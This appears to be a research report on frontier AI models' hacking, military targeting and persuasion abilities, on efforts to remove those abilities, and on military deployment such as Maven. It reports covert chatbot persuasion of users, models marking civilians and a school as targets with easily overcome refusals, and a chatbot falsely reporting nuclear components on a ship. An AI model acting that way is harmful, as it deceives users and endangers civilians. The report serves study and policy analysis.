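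The models' advantage seems to come from volume. Models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the experimenters held a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Across all human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far it moved people. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 percent, so false claims seem to have helped too.

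In the last experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best until then, competed with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more per person and the canvassers raised 6.6 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

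Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade people who are using it for other purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

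Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a ballot proposal, those shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, so 0.034 is tiny compared with the ordinary differences between people.

The stealth chatbot had few chances to raise basic income and did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten people never heard it mention the subject, even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to the home page. Rarity doesn't fully explain the weak effect, because people who did hear the arguments moved by only about 0.07. A sentence or two slipped into a conversation about household budgets is much less exposure than fifteen minutes of argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were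 less willing to recommend it.

The two studies have similar findings on what a persuasive conversation can do but different findings on how often one happens. Neither reproduces an influence operation. The stealth experiment imitates a company that secretly steers its own customers, which a foreign agency could do only if it controlled a popular chatbot. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues is closer to the work of the Internet Research Agency, which posted comments and messaged strangers, but its participants had agreed to a long chat for pay. It is still unknown whether strangers online would stay for fourteen minutes, and this matters more than whether the model argues better than a debating champion.

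*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested how persuasive seven models from four companies were, in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, a chat about college tuition for illegal immigrants raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign video. Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. Telling the chatbot to rely on facts made Claude slightly more persuasive and GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, so persuasion scores depend partly on the prompt.

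### The scores side by side

The hacking column below gives average progress through "The Last Ones" and the number of full solutions, unless it names another test. The targeting column gives the median error for photographs and for text, followed by the share of drone launches that hit. "Not found" means no score turned up, though somebody may well have run the test.

| Model | Hacking | Targeting | Persuasion |
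|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 steps; a later version finished 6 of 10 runs | 37 km; 20 km; 13% | not found |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not found | 47 km; 21 km; 10% | not found |
| Claude Opus 5 | not found | 181 km; 22 km; 20% | not found |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not found | 384 km; 31 km; 0.7% | 0.815 standard deviations in one chat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 steps | not found (strategy examination: A) | best of six models; 21.3 pence in donations |
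| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 steps; 1 of 10 runs | 385 km; 26 km; 1.6% | not found |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 32 steps | text only: 31 km | not found |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not found | not found | 0.560 standard deviations in one chat |
| GPT-5.5 | finished 3 of 10 runs | not found | not found |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy: 12 of 12 runs | not found | not found |

No model has a score in all three columns. Opus 4.6 comes closest if a strategy examination counts as a targeting test, which is a generous reading. The persuasion figures for Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 come from a separate one-conversation test that Velez and colleagues ran to check their chatbot's models. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.1, so some of the gap between them could be due to chance.

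Three models have both a hacking score and a text-location score, and Mythos Preview leads on both, followed by Kimi K3 and then GLM-5.2. Two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is only weak evidence of a shared skill. Opus 4.6 did best in both the persuasion experiments and the War College examination, possibly because both tests reward long, organised answers full of information. The War College panels had to interrupt Claude, which spoke for nine or ten minutes where other models stopped after one.

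How Kimi K3 compares with other models depends heavily on the task. It was level with Opus 5 at sorting people into categories, level with Sonnet 5 on the median photograph and nearly useless at steering the drone. A government that looked only at K3's hacking score would have learned little about these other abilities. AISI likewise warns that its comparison of open-weight and closed models, which covers hacking, supports no inferences about other capabilities.

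### Looking for one general ability

Psychologists noticed long ago that people who do well on one school test tend to do well on others. They explained the pattern with a general factor, a single number for each person that predicts part of every score. Researchers can do the same with AI models. They build a table with models as rows and tests as columns, and write each score as

*score = a × g + r*

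where *g* is the model's general ability, *a* is how strongly the test depends on it, and *r* is whatever is particular to that model on that test. If scores and *g* are put on a standard scale and the *r* parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their two values of *a*. Tests with values of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, should correlate at 0.72. The researchers then ask how much of the variation in the whole table one *g* per model can explain. If it explains nearly all, a model's general score predicts its hacking score, and nobody needs to test hacking separately to get a rough idea.

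CAISI relies on a similar assumption within hacking. It combines results from many tasks with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. In its simplest form, each model has one ability and each task one difficulty, and the gap between them determines the odds of success. On CAISI's scale, 400 more points of ability multiply the odds by ten. This let CAISI place Kimi K3 on its general cyber scale using only ExploitBench results, though with a wider margin of error than for models with more results. If skills within hacking vary as much as Irregular's evasion scores suggest, a single benchmark is weak evidence for K3's place on the general scale.

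Anthropic's numbers allow a small test of whether models rank similarly on different targeting tasks. From best to worst, the five models that took both tests rank Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Kimi K3, Sonnet 5 on text location, and Opus 5, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5, Kimi K3, Sonnet 5 on drone hits. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, is 0.7. Random orders of five would produce a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12 times in 100. Among the top three alone the correlation is −0.5, because Opus 5 ranks first on drone hits but third at locating people. The overall correlation comes from the gap between three strong models and two weaker ones. This seems typical of a single factor, which can separate strong models from weak ones much better than it can separate the leaders from each other.

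Even a high correlation has explanations other than a shared skill. Companies train each generation of models with more computing power and more varied data, so scores on unrelated tests will rise together. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated that results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software work in general, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two rates are close and hacking uses programming skill, so a common cause is likely, but any two quantities that grow steadily over the same period will correlate.

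Of the three skills, persuasion fits a general factor least well. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models more persuasive, and the models they tested beat campaign advertising, which an older model in a similar study had not. But their ranking of models suggests that the link is not close. Grok 4 was the least persuasive model they tested, although its maker reported a score of 50.7 percent on a broad test of expert knowledge, about double that of OpenAI's o3 from three months before. If persuasion depends mostly on writing many claims quickly, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a middling model can do it. That would fit the result for DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that was far from the best of 2026 but moved opinion by more than half a standard deviation in one conversation. An influence program may therefore need a much less advanced model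 than a hacking program does.

These figures all compare one model with another, so they do not show whether hacking and planning use the same parts of a model's network or are separate abilities that the model learned because its training data contained both. Experiments that remove one ability from a model and measure what else gets worse address this more directly.

### What the tests leave out

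Most of the simulations lack an opponent. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a planted route to the goal. Zero Energy removed the planted route but still had nobody watching. Scores fell sharply in tests that included resistance. Anthropic's models flew well on a clean navigation signal but mostly failed on a false one. They hit parked cars but not evading ones. Hacking scores might well fall similarly on a defended network, particularly as evasion is the skill in which Irregular saw almost no improvement.

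Other omissions make the models look weaker than they would be in use. In the drone tests, each model had a fixed number of flights, no internet and no human partner to spot its mistakes, so Anthropic regards the results as a lower bound. In the text-location test, the company blocked searches that might identify the writer, which is the first thing a real intelligence service would try. AISI limits the computing a model may use per attempt and finds that performance would probably keep rising beyond that limit. The drone, photograph and hacking scores can therefore be too high in one respect and too low in another, and no one knows which error is larger.

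AISI and CAISI also switched off the closed models' safeguards before testing them. The scores therefore describe what a government would get if it held the weights or had a special arrangement with the developer. An ordinary customer would meet refusals and account checks. Kimi K3's own safeguards, however, did not stop it from attempting attacks. Models in general seem to rarely refuse persuasion tasks. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots carried out the task in every conversation.

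None of these tests measures uplift, the difference between what people can achieve with a model and without it. Anthropic says so about its own tests, though it expects models to give small groups expertise they never had and to help states that are short of analysts or engineers. Comparing a model with GeoGuessr champions or debaters shows how well it works alone, not how much it would help a novice or a trained analyst. For an intelligence service that already has analysts, the gain depends on how much time they spend reading and sorting. The drone tests don't cover hardware. A group with good steering software still needs airframes, motors, explosives and somewhere to test them, and those were often the harder part even before models could write code.

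In the targeting tests, a model scores a point for linking two accounts to one person or for placing a photograph in the right city. The tests don't score a model on whether that person is taking part in hostilities or whether an attack would harm bystanders, and they don't include the facts needed to judge, though both questions matter under the law of war.

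## Experiments on taking one ability out of a general-purpose model

If hacking depends on programming skill, removing a model's ability to hack should also make it somewhat worse at programming. Whether this happens is important for regulation, because a government could keep separate rules for cyber weapons if developers could supply a model that is bad at hacking and good at everything else.

In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Proud and Fram, who work at the American open-weight developer Reflection, define successful removal by two conditions. The model's score on the unwanted ability has to stay below a threshold τ, however an evaluator phrases the question and whatever further training an attacker does within a fixed budget. Its losses on everything else have to stay below another threshold, ε. Either condition is easy to meet alone, since a model with random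 weights meets the first and an untouched model meets the second, but meeting both at once is difficult.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company took cyber-related data out of the model's training and kept the general coding material. It did the same with the reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a model practises and training strengthens whatever led to success. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would push hacking ability beyond that of any existing model.

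Moonshot measured the effect of removing the security data by training a similar version that kept it. In the test, described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received a short hint and the source code and compiled program of software with a recently disclosed flaw, such as the Linux kernel. It had to make the program run code that the model chose, with the usual protections on. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. The older Kimi K3 solved 33 percent, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

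The effect is somewhat larger than it appears from those scores, because the share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5 to 19 percent. Allowing three attempts per task also brings the scores closer together. If all tasks were equally hard and each attempt independent, the model's success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54 to about 43 percent.

The comparison with Kimi K3 is less encouraging. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training added at the end. That extra training raised the hacking score by 48 points without the security data, which would have added another 9.5. So about five-sixths of the improvement came from training on other things, mainly coding and long multi-step tasks. The true share from general training may be lower, because a model that already scores 81 percent has little room to improve when the security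 data is added, but it would still be most of the improvement.

Maier concludes that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose. This is a little generous, since Moonshot traced part of the ability to security tasks in its own reinforcement learning. The removal came after K3 had finished its original training, and whatever K3 had learned about security carried over into K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's experiment therefore doesn't show what a developer could achieve by filtering from the start. It also doesn't show how quickly someone who downloads the weights could train the missing material back in.

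### Filtering the data before training

Two groups have filtered training data from the start, on much smaller models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights and tried to filter out biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every training document for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of the collection. In the looser version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

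The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and as well as before on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models that had learned the material and then received a safeguard against using it.

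In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical material from a model's training data while trying to keep biology. They tested filtering single tokens as well as whole documents, because a harmless article may contain one medical sentence. They measured the effect as a "compute slowdown", which is the computing used to train the filtered model divided by the computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, the slowdown was about 30 when they filtered documents and over 7,000 when they filtered tokens.

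The token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical examinations, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The slowdown also grew with model size, which is promising for filtering if the trend continues. But the largest model tested had 1.8 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has more than 1,500 times as many.

This method suits medicine and biology because they consist largely of facts, with a vocabulary that a filter can recognise. Hacking shares most of its vocabulary with ordinary programming, and Moonshot's result suggests that a model can work out much of the rest from general coding skill. The large slowdowns are therefore a poor guide to how much filtering would reduce a model's hacking ability.

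A search tool or other software around the model can also put the missing facts into its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied this way. Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles the model's internal processing of a forbidden subject, helped against this. No defence they tested held up against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. An intelligence service with its own library of documents could do both.

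Filters make mistakes as well, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) presents a way to cope with them. Its method reserves some of the model's weights for a subject such as biology and steers what the model learns about that subject into them, so that a developer can delete them afterwards. Documents that the filter failed to label still mostly changed the reserved weights. When some labels were wrong, deleting these weights removed biology more thoroughly than filtering did. But the method has to be part of the original training, so it can't be used on a model that already exists.

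### Unlearning

Unlearning changes the weights of a trained model to suppress one ability. Regulators would find this more useful than filtering the training data, because a developer could respond to a worrying test result without training a new model. Proud and Fram tried existing methods on open models with up to 8 billion weights, using harmless stand-ins such as geography and Perl programming. No single method removed the ability, left related abilities intact and kept the ability from returning after fine-tuning.

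In one experiment, a model trained to refuse geography questions refused all 159. A small model then listed possible answers to each question, and the trained model was asked yes or no about each one. When the list included the right answer, the trained model picked it 90.8 percent of the time, compared with 96.2 percent for the same model before the training. The knowledge was clearly still in the weights, but an attacker would have gained little, because the small model did about as well alone over the full set of questions.

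Perl was harder to remove cleanly. The model processes text in 36 successive layers. When Proud and Fram edited all of them, the share of Perl problems it solved declined slowly at first and then fell from 45.5 to 11.4 percent within six training steps, which left almost no chance to stop at the right moment. In three of five later runs, the model lost too much of its ability in Bash, another scripting language, before it had lost enough Perl. The researchers then added Bash to the material the model was supposed to keep, but in all five new runs it still lost too much Bash before it had lost enough Perl.

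Editing a single layer did better, and all five runs reached the target without measurable damage elsewhere. But training on eight examples then restored at least half of the lost Perl ability in each run.

Very gentle edits could instead be lost to rounding. Developers train in a precise number format and usually publish in a coarser one, and the conversion erases any change smaller than half the gap between two neighbouring numbers in the coarser format. For a typical weight, that means any change below roughly 0.2 to 0.4 percent. A developer could therefore find that an edit works in testing, then publish a model that has lost much of it.

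Reflection would benefit from a method that worked, which makes the negative result more convincing. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, also concludes that existing methods mostly hide knowledge rather than remove it. It reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous knowledge that one well-known method had suppressed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) helps explain the damage to Bash. It kept the data and unlearning method fixed and varied how much of the network the knowledge to be removed shared with the knowledge to be kept. More sharing made the side effects worse.

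By contrast, *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a method that greatly reduced a model's scores on questions about offensive hacking and barely affected its general performance or its knowledge of ordinary computing. But these were written questions with known answers, and a model's failure to answer them doesn't show that it has lost the ability to break into a computer. Proud and Fram's geography experiment also shows that even an answer the model no longer gives may still be in its weights.

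Proud and Fram think that open-weight models aren't yet dangerous enough to make removing an ability critical. That may be true of biological weapons, their main concern, but it is harder to accept for hacking after Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder, AISI sees the growing hacking ability of open models as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

### Distillation

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, also tests whether abilities can be separated, because it shows which other abilities come along when someone copies only some of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns to copy the company's Claude models without permission, mostly aimed at coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. In its own research, Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied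 exchanges contain little about those subjects. The company attributes this to general reasoning, which contributes to nearly every task. Anthropic's safeguards do not carry over to the copy.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarming governments about copying, but the finding fits Moonshot's experience, in which hacking ability improved greatly without security data. The finding also creates a problem for any rule confined to one domain, because a developer could make its model refuse every question about hacking and still pass on part of the ability through the model's answers about ordinary programming.

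The copy need not be as good as the original. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers of Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models. But in the joint British and American tests, K3 did far worse than the leading American models at exploiting security flaws. The Decoder thought this gap supported the accusation. If the accusation is true, K3 may have gained more of Fable's general skill than of its hacking skill, perhaps because Fable refuses the most useful hacking requests.

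A developer can also use distillation to remove an ability, if it is willing to pay for a second round of training. Rathi and Radford cite a 2025 experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained a new model on the answers of a model that had gone through unlearning. The new model performed like one trained only on harmless data. The abilities a copy inherits seem to depend on which ones show in the original's answers.

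### Blocking a use and leaving the ability

Safeguards leave the ability in the weights and try to stop people from using it. Developers have concentrated them on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while conventional weapons have received less attention. In *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), the model-testing company Vals AI looked at conventional weapons by examining whether models would help to find targets. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI tested 14 models from eight developers.

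The tests had three parts. In the first, models marked targets in images from drones over a fictional battlefield in Ukraine. In the second, they reported whether people were visible in a longer drone survey. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result. In the third, they marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, in Iran, where a school stands beside a military complex.

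Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half of the models identified targets as soon as they were asked. Vals AI met no separate filter that blocked a request, and the models themselves rarely refused. When they did, their refusals were easy to overcome. Models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering or wounded soldiers as targets. Many marked the school in Minab, which the United States had bombed in February 2026, killing more than 150 civilians. Most continued the survey after seeing casualties.

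Vals AI asked the models for information that a weapon or an officer could act on, not for the decision to strike, which models usually refuse to make. It did not measure how accurately the models find real targets or whether their choices would comply with the law of war, and most of the drone images were artificial. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that the models are willing to help than that they would be useful to an army.

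A safeguard covers only the subjects for which a developer has built one. Blocking hacking requests does not block targeting requests, although one model can do both kinds of work. Developers can build a separate safeguard for each domain, and in this sense domain rules could work on models that run on their developer's servers. But these safeguards also turn away legitimate users. Anthropic found this in biology, where a filter cannot tell whether a chemist wants a drug or a poison. It concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it had checked.

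### Models trained for one job

A model's persuasiveness depends heavily on training for that task as well as on its general ability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and a well-chosen prompt up to 27 percent more. Larger models were also more persuasive, but that effect was smaller, as was the effect of tailoring arguments to the individual. After persuasion training, a small open-weight model with 8 billion weights did about as well as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

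The training made models more persuasive by getting them to put more information into each answer, which matches Hackenburg's later comparison with human debaters. The more persuasive models also made more false claims.

Companies also sell specialised models for hacking and war. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* (2026), a news digest from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents MAI-Cyber-1-Flash as Microsoft's competitor to the big security models. Smack Technologies, which WIRED has covered, builds models for military use. These products show that their makers expect customers to pay for specialisation, but they are weak evidence of better performance until someone tests them against a leading general-purpose model on the same tasks.

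Even if specialised training were proven to improve performance, the abilities would not be separable in the way a regulator needs. Persuasion training builds on a model that can already write, cyber training builds on one that can already write code, and both could start from the same general-purpose model. Specialised training gives a program a reason to keep its own version of the weights, which may keep programs apart in practice. A rule cannot rely on that separation, because a program without the specialised version still has most of the ability.

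### How far each ability can be separated

In these experiments, the easiest ability to separate from the rest of the model is detailed factual knowledge of a scientific subject, which belongs to none of the three programs. If the results for small models hold for large ones, a developer who filters the training data from the start can remove much of this knowledge for under 1 percent of the training cost. The model can still read documents that users give it, so filtering protects best against people who don't already have them. Rules about biological weapons could probably use this method.

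Hacking can be only partly separated from a model's other abilities. Moonshot's removal took 9.5 points off a score of 90.5, and the company kept general coding ability because customers buy the model for it. Removing more would probably mean removing coding data too, and defenders would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software. Filtering the data from the start of training might work better than Moonshot's removal did, but so far the strong results come from subjects that have much less in common with programming.

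The evidence on removing targeting ability is indirect, because the filtering and unlearning experiments dealt with other subjects. Models already lack some of this ability because public data contains little radar or classified imagery, and developers can keep it that way by not acquiring any. Other parts, such as working out where a holiday photograph was taken or matching two accounts to one person, rely on ordinary reading and vision. A developer might weaken a model's ability to locate photographs by removing those with locations attached from its training data, but this would also make the model less useful to journalists who check where pictures come from. It is hard to see what a developer could remove to prevent account matching.

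Persuasion looks like the hardest ability to remove, because models persuade mainly by writing many relevant claims quickly, and any model that answers questions well does this too. Models also don't learn persuasion from any recognisable body of text.

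## What armed forces and intelligence services have deployed

Evidence that states use the same models for targeting, hacking and influence work has to come from contracts, officials' statements and leaks, because test scores only measure what a model can do on set problems. American officials talk openly about targeting software, partly because they want money for it. Few governments discuss their hacking, and hardly any admit to propaganda. The best-documented case by far is therefore the Maven Smart System, the software that grew out of Project Maven.

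### The Maven Smart System, step by step

Maven is a decision-support system, software that gathers information and proposes options, such as targets, to a human who decides. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports that the Maven system at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

The work starts with image recognition, which developed from the detector that Cukor's team built in 2017. Computer-vision models search live drone and satellite footage and draw a yellow box around each possible target, and an analyst confirms or rejects the label. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad weather. Newer detectors may do better, but these error rates give the Pentagon a clear reason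 to keep people checking the labels.

Once a user selects a target, a recommendation algorithm lists the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the same video feeds, and none of these steps requires a language model.

The language model handles tasks surrounding these steps. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and draft possible courses of action. Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed list tools for asking questions about uploaded documents, building assistants, and building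 small functions without writing code. A language model also searches the rules on what intelligence the United States may share with each ally.

Accounts differ on whether the language model picks targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls Claude an add-on, because Maven could combine data and assess damage before language models existed. It says Claude makes the other modules easier to operate and doesn't recommend targets directly. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude to generate and prioritise targets.

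These accounts may describe the same thing. If an officer types a request and Claude turns other modules' detections into a ranked list, one observer could call that operating the software and another choosing targets. Either way, the ranking matters because officers short of time will look hardest at the top of the list.

| Step | Image recognition and other older software | Language model | People |
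|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects | Marks possible targets in video and satellite images | Looks for patterns across many detections | Analysts confirm or reject the labels |
| Building the target list | Compares detections with military databases | Answers typed requests; may sort and rank | Intelligence staff keep the database and a list of sites not to strike |
| Choosing a weapon | Ranks the available aircraft and weapons | Drafts courses of action | A specialist matches weapon to target and a lawyer advises the commander |
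| Striking | Passes on the order | No reported role | An officer decides |
| Assessing damage | Supplies video and damage assessments | May review damage reports and help to draw up new lists | Officers watch the result |

Much of Maven's gain in speed came before Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Palantir announced only in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, so that result cannot be due to Claude. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models have since made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This is one person's estimate, and nobody has published measurements to support it.

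The program added a general-purpose language model to Maven's specialised system. Maven still needs its trained detectors, as Khlaaf and colleagues' doubts about sensor data would suggest. The language model took over the reading, comparing and drafting that had kept many of the staff busy. Cukor said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

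The same software now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). Its users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 in September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps widened its own access on 1 October. The user count is weak evidence of how widely the software is used for targeting, because many of the new users may be clerks and planners.

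### Iran and Venezuela

The United States began bombing Iran with Israel on 28 February 2026, in a campaign it called Operation Epic Fury. On 8 April the White House said that US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said publicly that Maven helped them do it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that this let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

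The strike rate was highest on the first day. According to CSIS, Maven helped US forces to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. Kane and Chaudhry put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution. The first day's total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles the United States had moved into range, and on target lists that intelligence staff had started before the war.

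Claude's part in the campaign is harder to establish. Stanley and Cooper talked about Maven and AI tools in general, and the detailed claims about Claude, including what it contributed to particular strikes, came from newspapers quoting unnamed people. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters in September that the Pentagon had moved all of its Maven work off Anthropic's models "months ago". He also said that it had relied on a single model, as Vincent reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). Claude was therefore the language model in Maven when the war began.

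The evidence on Venezuela is thinner. On 3 January 2026, American special forces captured President Nicolás Maduro while aircraft struck military targets around Caracas. Six weeks later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), which recounts both reports, does not name any task that Claude performed. The reporting is reasonable evidence that the planners had access to Claude, but weak evidence that it did any targeting, since it could have been used only to summarise documents.

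### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Many models marked this school as a target when Vals AI showed them satellite images. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of the military's inquiry, citing officials who asked not to be named. The Defense Intelligence Agency had passed on old data that labelled the building as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Satellite pictures showed that it had been fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The officials had considered whether AI was to blame but thought human error was much more likely.

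A later account gives the software a larger role in the strike. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. Staff entered the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag outdated records, though it is unclear why. The officials counted overreliance on Maven as one of three failures, alongside bad intelligence and old imagery. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on any such team reviewed the site before the launch.

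According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had repeatedly warned staff to check old intelligence, and that staff ignored the warnings for the sake of "expediency". This differs from Bloomberg's account, in which people trusted software to warn them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in a different program from Maven, or if different users treated the same program differently. Palantir, which has a clear interest in the matter, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

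None of these accounts says that Claude, or any other language model, chose or ranked the school as a target. They don't rule it out either, because the reports about Claude disagree on its role in drawing up and ranking the target list. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. Even if the inquiry clears the language model, the people who relied on Maven will remain responsible. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, because it had failed to do everything feasible to check the target.

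The US military responded to the Minab strike by using more AI. Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions a simpler proposal to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps, where the school was visible. General-purpose models are good at comparing records in different formats, so the Minab strike may move them closer to the choice of targets.

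Torpey also describes an incident in which a language model was clearly at fault. A special operations analyst used a chatbot that falsely reported nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship.

### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

American military personnel mostly use these models for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a website that gives more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini. In its first five months, 1.3 million people used the site. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified information, and the Pentagon presents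 ChatGPT as a tool for planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Those numbers show wide access more than deep use. One official told Vincent that programs can't connect to GenAI.mil and that it can't work inside an inbox. The same official pays for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes with it achieved as much as four hours on government systems. But the Pentagon says users have deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the site. The two statements may mean different things by "agent", because an assistant with saved instructions is much simpler than a program that acts by itself in other systems.

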